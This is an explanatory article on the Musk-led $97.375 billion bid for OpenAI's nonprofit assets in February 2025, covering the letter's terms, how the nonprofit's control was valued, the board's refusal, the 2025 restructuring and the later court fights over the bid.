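# The Musk-led $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI's nonprofit assets, February 2025

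## What was offered, and for what

On 10 February 2025, Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, and a group of investors offered $97.375 billion for all the assets of OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit that controlled the maker of ChatGPT. Its board unanimously refused four days later (Ghaffary and Metz, 2025, *‘OpenAI is not for sale’*), and no sale followed. The offer became an exhibit in Musk's existing lawsuit against OpenAI, and both sides used it up to the trial in 2026.

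### OpenAI before the bid

Musk, Sam Altman (later its chief executive) and others founded OpenAI as a Delaware nonprofit in December 2015. Musk co-chaired its board until February 2018. In its April 2025 counterclaims against him, OpenAI (2025) alleged that he had demanded a majority stake in a planned for-profit arm and control of it, then proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, and quit when his co-founders turned him down. In 2023 he founded a competitor, xAI.

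OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, after Musk had left. In a post on its structure, OpenAI (2024) said it had raised $137 million in cash donations and thought it would need about $10 billion. Donors were not going to supply that much, so it created a company that could take money from investors but that the nonprofit would control. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a fixed cap, and any further profit would go to the nonprofit. Some caps were as high as 100 times the original investment, according to Obsolete's *Why Did Elon Musk Just Offer to Buy Control of OpenAI*.

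OpenAI still had this arrangement in February 2025 but wanted to change it. Under the plan it published on 27 December 2024, the for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The new corporation would run OpenAI's business and issue ordinary shares. The nonprofit would receive some of those shares, at a value set by independent financial advisers, and would hire staff to do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have continued to exist, so OpenAI objects when Musk calls the plan a "conversion". But the nonprofit would also have given up control of the company, which is what most of the argument has been about.

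In October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024) reported that the investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not finish the conversion within two years. OpenAI has described the terms more loosely, saying that investors in its recent rounds insisted on conditions that would release them from some funding commitments, or let them take their money back with interest, if it failed to simplify its capital structure.

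Musk was trying to stop the conversion in court. He had sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024, dropped that case in June and filed a new one in federal court in August. In November he asked the federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, for an order blocking the change while the case went on. She heard argument on 4 February 2025 and had not ruled when the bid arrived six days later. (She denied the request in March, and in 2026 she dismissed his claims after a jury sided with OpenAI, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported.)

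On 7 January, Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, had also written to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, asking them to open up bidding so that the market would set a price on the nonprofit's assets. *Unsolicited offer complicates Sam Altman's plans to convert OpenAI to a for-profit* (Toonkel and Jin, 2025), the *Wall Street Journal* article that broke the news of the bid, mentioned that request.

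### Why the offer was for assets

OpenAI, Inc. is a charity with no shareholders, so it could not be bought the way a company can, although many of the first reports described a bid to buy it. When a company's directors oppose a bid, the bidder can make an offer directly to its shareholders. OpenAI, Inc.'s directors could reject the bid without that risk. Brian Galle, a law professor at Georgetown, explained in The Gray Market's *Archival Gray* that a hostile takeover requires owners to buy from, which the nonprofit did not have.

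A charity can sell its assets, however. Jill Horwitz, a law professor at UCLA, gave the example of nonprofit hospitals, many of which have sold their assets to for-profit chains. In *Elon Musk’s OpenAI bid creates a legal maze and investor uncertainty* (Goldman, 2025), she said that the nonprofit's board decides whether to sell, and that a sale this large would also involve the state attorneys general and the courts. The money would have to stay in charitable use. So if the deal had gone through, OpenAI, Inc. would have remained a very rich charity but no longer controlled OpenAI.

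The bid was mainly for the nonprofit's control of the for-profit companies and its claim on profits above the caps. Obsolete assumed this on the day of the bid, and the text of the offer, which came out two days later, confirmed it. A buyer would have replaced the nonprofit at the top of the structure, and Microsoft and the other investors would have kept their own interests below it, so $97.375 billion was not a price for the whole of OpenAI. At the time, OpenAI was discussing a new investment that would have valued the whole at up to $300 billion.

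### The letter of 10 February

The offer was a letter of intent, which proposes the terms of a deal and leaves the binding contract for later. Toberoff (2025) emailed it to the ten directors of OpenAI, Inc., including Altman. The letter is three pages long, with a one-page exhibit of the main commercial terms. It became public on 12 February, when OpenAI's lawyers filed it in Musk's lawsuit.

**The buyers.** Toberoff wrote on behalf of X.AI Corp. (Musk's xAI), Baron Capital Group, Valor Management, Atreides Management, Vy Fund III, Emanuel Capital Management, Eight Partners VC "and others". Musk is not listed in his own name, and the letter doesn't break down how much each buyer would pay. Mathews (2025), in *Elon Musk sets May 10 deadline for $97.4 billion*, wrote that Musk had signed the letter, but the filed copy doesn't show his signature. It ends with Toberoff's name, followed by four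 blank signature blocks marked "[BUYER]" and a blank one for OpenAI, Inc.

The buyers "would expect to acquire" all the assets for about $97.375 billion and expected to pay entirely in cash. They had arrived at the figure after a "limited review of selected financial and other information", including OpenAI's past results and some projections. Toberoff did not say where the projections came from. OpenAI later alleged that it had never published any projections or given any to Musk or the other named investors.

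The buyers also based their price on the assumption that OpenAI's public statements about its "ownership and complete control" of the for-profit companies were accurate. They were offering nearly $100 billion, mostly for control, and had not seen the contracts that defined it. If an agreement with an investor limited what the nonprofit could make the company do, or prevented the nonprofit from transferring its powers, the assets would have been worth much less, and the buyers would have had grounds to lower the price or withdraw.

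The exhibit's "Source of Financing" section is a single sentence that doesn't name a source. In it, the buyers stated that they would not make the deal conditional on borrowing from third parties. This has some value to a seller, because a buyer with a financing condition can back out if a loan falls through. But Toberoff attached no commitment from a bank or an investor, and the next clause left the buyers a much broader way to back out.

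The offer was subject to **due diligence**, a buyer's inspection of a company's books, contracts and staff before committing to a purchase. The results had to be "satisfactory to Buyer in its sole discretion", so the buyers could have withdrawn over anything they found and disliked. They wanted a full legal, financial and tax review of the nonprofit and the for-profit companies, with an audit. They also wanted to examine OpenAI's financial projections and the drivers of its revenue growth in detail, and to hold detailed discussions with management. Under the letter, OpenAI, Inc. was to give them access to its facilities, books and records, and to particular employees on reasonable request.

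One of these buyers competed directly with OpenAI, and the letter has no confidentiality clause. Buyers and sellers often cover confidentiality in a separate agreement, so the omission may not mean much. But if the board had signed the letter as written, it would have agreed to show its records to a competitor, and nothing in the letter would have limited how the competitor could use them.

The buyers expected to close within thirty days of finishing due diligence, but set no date for finishing it. The letter would lapse on 10 May 2025, or earlier if the parties signed a final contract or agreed in writing to end the letter, or if the buyers received a written refusal from OpenAI, Inc. On 14 February William Savitt, a lawyer for OpenAI, sent Toberoff the board's refusal, from which the Inquirer quoted. Under the letter's terms, this ended the offer almost three months before the May date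 that had made the headlines.

Texas law would govern the offer, and any dispute would go to the federal court for the Western District of Texas or, failing that, a state court in Austin. Musk lives in Texas, while OpenAI, Inc. is a Delaware corporation with its offices in San Francisco, and the lawsuit between the two was in Oakland. The final price and terms would depend on "any necessary consents or approvals", which had to include approval from the attorneys general of two states and possibly, because xAI was part of the bid, from competition regulators.

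### What would have bound anyone

The letter did not bind OpenAI on 10 February because nobody had signed it on OpenAI's behalf. Even a signature would not have committed OpenAI to sell. Under the first clause, both sides' rights and obligations in the purchase would be "only as set forth in the Definitive Agreement", the final contract they had yet to negotiate. The buyers were not committed to buy either. They put down no deposit and offered no fee if they withdrew, and they did not ask OpenAI, Inc. to stop talking to other bidders.

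A countersigned letter would probably have imposed some obligations in the meantime. OpenAI, Inc. would have had to open its books, make staff available, and use reasonable efforts to keep running the business as before. Each side would have paid its own costs, the only obligation that would have outlived the letter. Toberoff did not mark which clauses were binding, as drafters of letters of intent often do, so a court might have had to decide how far the first clause limited the others.

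 OpenAI, Inc. could in any case have ended all of these duties, apart from paying its own costs, by declining in writing.

### What Musk and his lawyer told the press

Most people heard about the bid through Toberoff's statements to reporters, and several of the best-known promises come from those statements, not the letter. In the statement Toonkel and Jin quoted, Musk wanted OpenAI to return to being an "open-source, safety-focused force for good", but the letter has nothing about open source or safety. The omission matters because, as Galle told The Gray Market, a charity's board can't accept an offer on price alone and would need legally binding assurances that the new owner would respect the charity's aims. The consortium left any such assurances to the final contract.

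In his statement, Toberoff also promised that the funds would serve only OpenAI, Inc.'s original charitable mission, according to NBC Bay Area's *Musk-led investor group offers $97.4 billion for OpenAI*. This promise is also missing from the letter, though it would have added fairly little because the law already required the nonprofit to keep the proceeds in charitable use.

Reports give two versions of the group's promise to beat other bidders, neither of which is in the letter. Toonkel and Jin reported Toberoff as saying that the group was prepared to match or exceed any higher bid, and other writers repeated this as a firm commitment. Law360's *Elon Musk-Led Group Makes $97.4B OpenAI Takeover Bid* (2025) quoted weaker wording from the statement, that the investors were "prepared to consider matching or exceeding higher bids".

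The evidence for a possible merger between xAI and OpenAI is weaker. Toonkel and Jin reported in the *Journal* that the two could merge after a deal, but they didn't cite a source, and other outlets that repeated this credited the *Journal*. In their letter, the buyers wrote only that they would decide the deal's structure after reviewing tax and other legal questions.

Altman answered on X, which Musk had bought for $44 billion in 2022, when it was called Twitter. "No thank you but we will buy twitter for $9.74 billion," he wrote, naming a tenth of Musk's offer. Musk replied "swindler". Rose Chan Loui, who directs a center on nonprofit law at UCLA, said on 80,000 Hours' *Emergency pod* that the answer had to come from the nonprofit's board, not Altman, and that the board had yet to respond.

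## The price of the nonprofit's control and the board's refusal

### How a refused offer can still raise a price

OpenAI's board was free to refuse the bid, but the conversion made the bid awkward. A charity must receive fair value for assets like control of OpenAI and a claim on its profits, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California could each go to court if they thought the nonprofit hadn't.

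The right to control OpenAI isn't traded, so it had no market price. Suppose OpenAI's financial advisers had valued it at $35 billion. Before the bid, a sceptical attorney general could only have countered with another estimate. Afterwards, she could have asked why the charity was accepting $35 billion in shares of its own subsidiary when outsiders had offered $97.4 billion in cash. The board might have been able to justify this, but it would have had to do so even after refusing the bid.

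Ghaffary and Metz pointed out that a bigger share for the nonprofit would mean a smaller one for Microsoft, employees and new investors. Obsolete guessed that Altman would complete the conversion anyway, but would have less left to offer future funders.

Both states were already asking about value. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, had opened a review on 9 October 2024, four months before the bid. Her office represents the beneficiaries of Delaware charities, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity", as the Delaware Department of Justice noted in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In a brief she filed in late December, Jennings listed four things she had to review:

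- whether the deal would destroy or impair the charitable purpose of OpenAI's assets
- whether any for-profit company involved would keep to that purpose
- whether OpenAI's directors were meeting their fiduciary duties, meaning their legal duties of care and loyalty
- whether the deal passed Delaware's "entire fairness" test, a strict standard that covers both the price and how the parties reached it.

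The Markup (2025) reported that a California deputy attorney general had written to OpenAI on 6 December to ask about its plans and the value of its assets, which he called "irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose".

Toberoff wanted bidders to determine what the nonprofit's assets were worth. In his letter of 7 January, he argued that competitive bidding would "protect the public's beneficial interest", according to Reuters' *Musk asks state AGs to auction off OpenAI stake in nonprofit restructuring* (2025). According to a Financial Times article in the NZ Herald, he suggested that only an auction could ensure that the nonprofit got the most for its assets. The article also noted that an auction could let an outside investor gain control of OpenAI. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that "Elon is engaging in lawfare" (Deccan Herald, 2025). No auction followed, and five weeks after his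 letter Toberoff submitted a bid himself.

Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's money, described the bid in much the same way when he testified in April 2026. He thought Altman was "on both sides of the table", negotiating for both the nonprofit and the company that would compensate it. According to The Verge's *The craziest part of Musk v. Altman*, Birchall said the group bid to create a market price that the attorney general would have to consider.

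For an attorney general assessing the value of the nonprofit's assets, the bid was evidence that somebody valued them highly, but much weaker evidence than a signed contract with committed funding. Fair market value usually means the price that a willing buyer and a willing seller would agree on if both were well informed and neither was under pressure. The consortium had not inspected OpenAI's books and could withdraw at will. It also included a competitor, which might pay more than an ordinary investor would to gain control of a rival.

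### The numbers

Obsolete cited two press reports on what OpenAI planned to give the nonprofit. In October 2024 The Information reported a share of at least 25 percent, then worth $37.5 billion. In late January 2025 the Financial Times reported about $30 billion, with the final figure still undecided. The table shows both figures and the bid as percentages of OpenAI's October 2024 valuation and of the highest valuation under discussion in February.

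| Amount | What it was | Share of $157 billion | Share of $300 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | Plan reported in January 2025 | 19% | 10% |
| $37.5 billion | Plan reported in October 2024 | 24% | 12.5% |
| $97.375 billion | The consortium's offer | 62% | 32% |

The bid was 3.2 times the lower figure, $30 billion, and 2.6 times the higher one, $37.5 billion. But the higher figure was out of date by February, because it was a quarter of $150 billion, roughly OpenAI's valuation before it raised $6.6 billion in October. At a valuation of $300 billion, a quarter would have been $75 billion, and the bid was only 30 percent more than that. The gap was much larger if OpenAI intended to hand over a fixed $30 billion while its valuation doubled. It is unclear from the press reports which plan OpenAI would have followed.

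The $300 billion valuation is also uncertain because it was the top of a range discussed in unfinished talks. *Musk's Bid for OpenAI* (Del Grosso, 2025) reports that OpenAI planned to raise another $40 billion. If the valuation included that money, the existing business was worth $260 billion and the bid was 37 percent of that.

The buyers were also seeking the power to direct the company, rather than an ordinary 32 percent shareholding. Buyers usually pay a **control premium** for that power, on top of the value of the shares. Obsolete put the typical premium at 20 to 30 percent, with some as high as 70 percent. On a value of $300 billion, premiums of 20 to 70 percent would be $60 billion to $210 billion. At 32 percent of that value, the bid was just above the typical premium, so it was not an absurd price for control.

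The bid is only partly comparable to an ordinary takeover premium. Someone who buys a $300 billion company at a 30 percent premium pays $390 billion and owns all of it. Musk's group would have gained control but left most of the economic value with the other investors. Part of its $97.4 billion would also have paid for the nonprofit's economic interests, including the profits above the caps. If those interests were worth, for illustration, $30 billion, about $67 billion would have been left for control, or 22 percent of $300 billion.

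Some people doubted that control of OpenAI could be priced. Michael Dorff, who directs a business law institute at UCLA, told Obsolete that if artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most human work) was five years away, control could be worth "almost infinite amounts of money". He expected litigation over it. Encode, an advocacy group that filed a brief supporting Musk's position, called control a "priceless" charitable asset that the nonprofit should not sell for $97.375 billion or any higher sum.

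### Where the figure came from

There are three accounts of how the consortium arrived at $97.375 billion. In their letter, the buyers attributed it to OpenAI's past results and some projections. In its counterclaims, OpenAI alleged that the number was a joke about 974 Praf, a character in Iain Banks's science fiction novel *Look to Windward*, and pointed out that Musk had taken names for SpaceX craft from Banks's fiction. At the trial, Birchall testified that he got the figure from the legal team, not from Musk, and didn't remember who had chosen it. When the judge asked whether anyone besides Toberoff had produced the analysis behind it, he couldn't recall anyone.

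OpenAI's allegation that the price was a joke based on a novel is plausible, given Musk's taste in fiction, but thinly supported. Its source was an opinion column in the Guardian, and the match depends on rounding the letter's figure of $97.375 billion to $97.4 billion.

All three accounts could also be partly true. A lawyer could have started from a valuation, ended up near $97 billion and adjusted the figure for fun. But none of the accounts includes a calculation. Birchall said he gave prospective investors no numbers except the total, which is odd for a purchase of this size, and he did not describe any financial model behind the price. The arithmetic above shows that the price was defensible, but not that anyone had worked it out this way.

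### From the offer to the refusal

Altman responded first, on X, and also told reporters that the bid was a competitor's tactic to "slow us down". Andrew Nussbaum, a lawyer for the board, said that week that the directors' "sole fiduciary duty" was to the mission of building artificial general intelligence that benefits humanity, and that it was "not up to a competitor" to decide what served that mission.

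On 12 February, Musk's lawyers told the court that he would withdraw the bid if the board agreed to "take the 'for sale' sign off its assets by halting its conversion", according to The Hill's *Musk will drop OpenAI offer if it remains a nonprofit* (2025). Otherwise, they argued, the charity should receive "what an arms-length buyer will pay for its assets". An arm's-length buyer is one with no ties to the seller. They still called the bid a "serious offer", according to a Reuters story carried by Zawya.

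OpenAI's board unanimously rejected the bid on 14 February. Its chair, Bret Taylor, said that OpenAI was not for sale and called the bid Musk's "latest attempt to disrupt his competition". He added that any reorganisation would strengthen the nonprofit. In a letter to Toberoff that day, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI unanimously rejects Elon Musk's $97.4 billion takeover bid*, Savitt wrote that Musk's court filing had added "new material conditions", which showed that the bid was "in fact not a bid at all". He also wrote that the proposal, even as first presented, was "not in the best interests of OAI's mission". The written refusal ended the letter of intent.

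I would not put much weight on Savitt's first ground as a matter of contract.

The buyers could already withdraw for almost any reason, so their promise to withdraw for one more left OpenAI no worse off. The filing was more useful to OpenAI as evidence of Musk's motive. Most buyers don't offer to withdraw if the seller keeps its assets, and Musk's offer suggests that he cared at least as much about stopping the conversion as about owning the assets.

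### Whether the board could refuse, and how it decided

OpenAI, Inc.'s directors owe their duty to its mission, whereas directors of an ordinary Delaware company who decide to sell control must seek the best price they reasonably can for the shareholders. Del Grosso wrote that a nonprofit's board need not sell to a hostile bidder, but must get fair market value if it does sell. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, thought OpenAI's board was "on perfectly solid footing to say no", but he also told Bloomberg that the board could not ignore what the bid meant for the value of the nonprofit's assets.

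The board had respectable mission-based reasons to refuse. One of the bidders was a direct competitor, and OpenAI later complained that the buyers' letter had not acknowledged its mission. But in February the board was itself planning to give up control, which is what Musk's lawyers meant by the "for sale" sign. The board answered that the new corporation would have the same mission as the nonprofit. That could justify choosing the conversion over Musk's group, even for less money, but it could not justify accepting less than fair value. Neither Taylor nor Savitt is quoted as calling the bid too low, so the refusal left the question of price unresolved.

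In April 2025, after OpenAI filed its counterclaims, Musk's legal team also said the directors would have seen how serious the offer was if they had "genuinely considered the bid, as they were obligated to do", PC Gamer reported. OpenAI said in the counterclaims that the board had met to discuss the letter, commissioned legal and financial analyses of its terms, asked senior employees for briefings and discussed what to do if Musk escalated.

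If that account is accurate, the board did a fair amount of work in four days on a three-page letter with no proof of financing. But OpenAI had a reason to make the review sound extensive, because it was claiming the cost from Musk. It also wrote that it had recognised the bid as a feint, which makes it harder to tell whether the directors were open to persuasion. They probably didn't need to be, because a board with good grounds to refuse a buyer at any price doesn't have to negotiate first. The financial analysis mattered more for the conversion, where the directors would have to defend a price of their own.

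### What the nonprofit got instead

On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, so the board did not have to defend a price for giving it up. The for-profit arm would still become a public benefit corporation, but the nonprofit would appoint the corporation's directors, could remove them at any time, and would have to consent to any sale.

By then, others were using the bid as a benchmark. On 9 April, a group of nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders cited it in the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition to Attorney General re OpenAI* (2025), which asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to make sure the "full value" of the charity's assets was protected. OpenAI's lawyers replied on 15 May, in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), that without a change of control the bid "would have no relevance even had that bid been genuine". This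 is right about most of the price, since the buyers were bidding largely for control. It is less convincing about the rest, because the nonprofit still needed fair value for the economic interests it was going to exchange for shares, including the profits above the caps.

The restructuring went through in October 2025, and neither attorney general objected. Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit controls the corporation through a special class of shares, Class N. The nonprofit's board may give up those shares, but it must notify California 21 days before consenting to a change of control. A future board could therefore sell control, which would reopen the dispute over its price.

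Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal for Delaware. Bonta agreed not to object, relying on OpenAI's representation that the terms were "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit.

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company, plus rights to further shares. OpenAI was then worth around $500 billion, so this stake was worth about $130 billion, a third more than the bid. By the end of 2025, the equity was worth $140.2 billion and the share rights $26.8 billion, about $167 billion in all, according to a tax filing obtained by the New York Times and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

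The foundation's stake has probably risen in value since then. In November 2026 OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). At 26 percent, the foundation's stake would be worth $325 billion. The foundation probably holds a smaller percentage now, because OpenAI has sold new shares, including in a $122 billion round in March, but even a 20 percent stake would be worth $250 billion.

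In hindsight, refusing the bid looks like a very good decision, but the directors couldn't have known that in February 2025. At the $300 billion valuation then under discussion, a 26 percent stake would have been worth $78 billion, about $19 billion less than the bid. The stake became worth more than the bid because OpenAI's valuation later rose.

Cash would also have been far easier to use than shares. The foundation awarded about $41 million in grants in 2025. If it had received the $97.375 billion and spent 5 percent a year, it could have given away nearly $4.9 billion annually without depending on one company's fortunes. It has promised $25 billion for health and protection against AI risks, but most of its wealth is in shares of a company that has not yet gone public.

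The foundation has control instead, and people disagree about how much that control means. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told both attorneys general that the nonprofit had been "little more than a rubber stamp" for the company. If that is still true, the foundation kept a power that a buyer might have valued more than the foundation does. The October terms give its control more substance on paper. The corporation's directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues, and a committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model.

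There is no direct evidence that the bid changed any of these terms. Jennings's office credited the May decision to "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta, and OpenAI credited its talks with both offices and with civic leaders. California's memorandum and Delaware's announcement don't mention the bid, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* (2025) doesn't name it as a cause. The final percentage is also close to the 25 percent that The Information reported four months before Musk's offer, although under the final terms the nonprofit kept control as well.

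The bid may still have had an indirect effect by making control look expensive, and so making it more attractive to leave control with the nonprofit. OpenAI alleged in April that the effort to raise the "floor" for the nonprofit's valuation had "already caused confusion". If the bid did enter anyone's calculations, the evidence is most likely to be in Moelis's work for Delaware and the financial analysis that OpenAI's board commissioned in February.

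## How both sides used the bid in court

### The request for an injunction

When the bid arrived, Gonzalez Rogers was still deciding whether to block the conversion while Musk's lawsuit went on. OpenAI's lawyers filed the bid letter with her two days later and argued that it contradicted Musk's case. He was asking her to keep OpenAI's assets in the charity while offering to buy them with a group of private investors.

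Musk's lawyers answered that he would drop the bid if the board halted the conversion. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of contradiction, because someone can think that a charity should keep its assets and also that, if it won't, it shouldn't sell them for too little. The answer is harder to reconcile with Musk being the buyer, since his lawsuit objected to private parties profiting from what the charity had built.

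The bid may also have weakened another part of Musk's request for a preliminary injunction. To get one, a plaintiff normally has to show that he will probably win and that, without it, he faces harm that money can't repair later. Musk had named a price at which he thought the assets could be sold, which could suggest that money could repair the harm.

Gonzalez Rogers denied the injunction on 4 March 2025, and her reported reasons concern OpenAI's early years, not the bid. Musk first had to show that his donations had created a charitable trust, meaning that OpenAI had accepted them on terms that bound it to a particular charitable purpose. She found this too uncertain to justify an injunction, calling it "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, and pointed to evidence that Musk had himself considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit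 company.

Fortune (2025) reported that the judge offered a trial as soon as autumn 2025, citing the public interest and the harm an unlawful conversion could do. She expected the whole case to take until 2027 or 2028, so an early trial could cover only part of it. The 2026 trial therefore dealt with a few of Musk's claims and left OpenAI's complaints about the bid for later.

### What OpenAI sued over

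OpenAI filed its counterclaims on 9 April 2025, against Musk and xAI but not the other named bidders. It filed them within Musk's lawsuit because a defendant generally has to raise claims arising from the same events there or lose them. Both counterclaims rest mainly on the bid, although news reports mostly described them as harassment claims and the filing also recounts years of hostile posts, legal threats and demands for documents.

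The first claim is for **unfair competition**. California law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. OpenAI alleged that the bid was unfair because Musk and xAI used it to hold back a competitor, which at least violated the spirit of antitrust law. It also alleged that the bid was fraudulent because they led the public to believe they wanted to buy the assets when they really wanted to disrupt OpenAI.

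The second claim is for **tortious interference with prospective economic advantage**, which means wrongfully disrupting a business relationship that would probably have benefited someone. OpenAI listed its relationships with investors, employees and customers. Competitors often disrupt each other's relationships, so California requires the conduct to be wrongful for some reason beyond the disruption itself. OpenAI relied on the unfair competition alleged in its first claim, so if that claim failed, the second would probably fail too.

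OpenAI needs its second claim, for interference, if it wants much money. Under the unfair competition law, a court can order a defendant to stop or to give back what he took, but it can't award damages. Musk took nothing from OpenAI by bidding for its assets, so he has little to give back. OpenAI could win damages for interference, and it also asked for punitive damages and an order forbidding further interference.

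OpenAI could most easily prove harm from the cost of responding to the bid, in advisers' fees and employees' time. These costs were real if the board responded as OpenAI said it did, but they are small compared with a $97.375 billion offer.

The larger alleged harms are vaguer. OpenAI was raising money in February 2025, and it alleged that the bid had made its dealings with investors "more costly and burdensome" and might raise its cost of capital. It named no investor who had pulled out or demanded better terms. It alleged only "on information and belief" that the bid had disrupted its relationships with employees and customers. Lawyers use that phrase for things their client believes but doesn't know first-hand, though a company would normally know first-hand whether its relationship with its own staff had been disrupted.

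OpenAI's valuation then rose sharply. OpenAI could still argue that it would have raised money on better terms without the bid, but it would need evidence from particular investors.

### Was there enough to call it a sham?

OpenAI relied on the bid's timing and publicity, as well as the missing proof of financing and the alleged joke in the price. Musk's group bid six days after the injunction hearing, while OpenAI's board was considering the conversion and talking to the attorneys general. OpenAI also alleged that Toberoff gave the bid letter to the *Wall Street Journal* before it reached the directors.

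The bid's publicity is consistent with either a real offer or a fake one. A buyer hoping for a friendly deal would normally approach the board in private, but bidders who expect a refusal often go public to put pressure on the directors. OpenAI also complained that the investors had done no due diligence, but this shows very little because the letter was partly a request to do some.

OpenAI's account of Musk's past also weakens its allegation. The same filing described his attempts to take control before he left, and quoted him as having written that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". Someone who had wanted OpenAI that badly could plausibly want to buy it. OpenAI needs to show that by 2025 he wanted to obstruct it instead, or at least that he didn't expect or intend this offer to lead to a purchase.

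Musk's legal team continued to insist that the offer was serious.

### The August 2025 ruling

Musk asked Gonzalez Rogers to dismiss or delay the counterclaims, The Star's *Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI's harassment claims denied in court* (2025) reported. She refused on 12 August. In the same order, she permanently dismissed three of Musk's claims, two of them for racketeering, according to Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025).

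One obstacle for OpenAI was California's litigation privilege. It protects people from most lawsuits over what they say in connection with a court case, so that they can sue, testify and negotiate settlements freely. The bid had some connection with Musk's lawsuit, because his lawyer in that case had sent the letter and both sides were arguing about it before the judge within two days.

But OpenAI also complained about what Musk's side had told the press. The judge found that promoting the bid in the media was too far removed from courtroom advocacy for the privilege to apply, according to Mealey's *Musk Must Mount Fight Against UCL Counterclaims In OpenAI Suit, Judge Says* (2025). This fits the purpose of the privilege, since a party can argue its case to a judge without announcing a takeover bid in a newspaper.

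Gonzalez Rogers found the counterclaims "sufficient" to proceed, as The Hill's *Judge rejects Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI harassment claims* reported. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would support a valid claim, so the ruling did not establish that the bid was a sham. OpenAI would still have to prove what Musk intended and what harm the bid had caused it.

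### What the jury could hear

The counterclaims weren't part of the 2026 trial, so the bid could matter there only as evidence about Musk's motives and credibility. Before the trial, Musk asked the judge to exclude all evidence about the bid, xAI's business practices and its chatbot, Grok, as irrelevant and unfairly prejudicial.

In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), dated 25 March, Gonzalez Rogers granted part of this request and denied part. She called Musk's involvement in xAI "highly relevant" because his credibility and possible financial incentives were at issue, but she would not allow a "mini-trial" about xAI and its articles of incorporation. She did not rule separately on the bid, but she rejected Musk's grounds for excluding the fourteen exhibits attached to his motion.

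The order also allowed OpenAI's witnesses to say that the company had negotiated with the attorneys general, but not what the attorneys general had decided. So a juror could have heard that Musk's group made the bid to influence California's review without learning that California hadn't objected to the final deal.

OpenAI's lawyers also had little evidence about the bid. The Verge reported that all discovery into it, meaning the exchange of documents and questioning of witnesses before trial, "had been blocked", but didn't say by whom. It also reported that Steven Molo, one of Musk's lawyers, had objected to questions about the deal at a deposition (an interview under oath) because they concerned privileged communications. Attorney-client privilege, which is separate from the litigation privilege, keeps confidential legal advice secret, but it doesn't cover a business deal just because lawyers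 worked on it.

### Musk's cross-examination

The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026. Musk had just dropped his fraud claims (Mekelburg and Burnson, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*, 2026). The jury was to consider whether OpenAI, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, and whether Microsoft had helped. According to Fortune (2026), Musk wanted an order undoing OpenAI's for-profit structure and $150 billion in damages, which would go to a charitable trust.

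Savitt used the bid to suggest that Musk had no principled objection to a for-profit OpenAI. The Mendocino Voice reported that he got Musk to agree that Tesla, SpaceX, Neuralink and xAI were all for-profit, and that xAI had not open-sourced its latest models. He then brought up the February 2025 offer, which Musk had made with several for-profit investors.

Musk had testified that he could accept outside investment in OpenAI as long as investors' returns were capped at a reasonable level. The bid was hard to reconcile with that position, because the assets included the nonprofit's claim on profits above the caps, which private investors would also have owned if the bid had succeeded. Musk could still say that he was offering the charity a better deal than Altman was, since it would have received $97.375 billion, but he could not easily say that his plan kept OpenAI's profits for the public.

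While the jury was out of the room, the judge called the trial "a gigantic irony" because Musk was building a for-profit company in the same field, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026).

### The note and Birchall's testimony

Musk's own lawyers brought up the bid on 30 April while questioning Birchall, Musk's money manager. Near the end of his testimony, one lawyer passed a note to the colleague questioning him. The colleague then asked Birchall whether he was familiar with xAI's bid for OpenAI's assets.

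Birchall answered that the group had wanted to create a market price. OpenAI's lawyers objected, and the judge struck the answer because Birchall hadn't shown how he knew this. Musk's lawyer then asked him about it again in smaller steps. On cross-examination, Bradley Wilson, a lawyer for OpenAI, asked how much of his account came from anyone other than lawyers. Birchall said he would have trouble separating that from what lawyers had told him. Wilson asked the judge to strike everything Birchall had said about the bid, and she sent the jury home early to hear the argument.

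The judge questioned Birchall herself. He couldn't remember discussing the bid with Musk, or with Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director and close associate of Musk. He had phoned prospective investors but said he took no part in discussions with Musk about when to send the letter. He didn't know that Toberoff represented some of the other bidders. As far as he knew, nobody in the group had documents from inside OpenAI. The judge told Birchall he was "not very convincing today" and at one point told Musk's lawyers to stop coaching him.

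She also asked Birchall whether a lawyer had told him that the bid was part of the litigation. He said no, it was strictly a business deal. His answer helped Musk against the allegation that the bid was a sham, but it undercut the earlier objections of Musk's lawyers, who had kept OpenAI from asking about the deal by treating it as privileged.

The judge asked who had written the note. The lawyer who passed it said that a junior colleague had, but eventually Toberoff stood up and took responsibility, saying he had thought the question "appropriate". "Sounds like you wanted to open the door, then," she replied. Lawyers say that one side "opens the door" when it brings up a subject that has been kept out of a trial, because the judge may then let the other side explore it.

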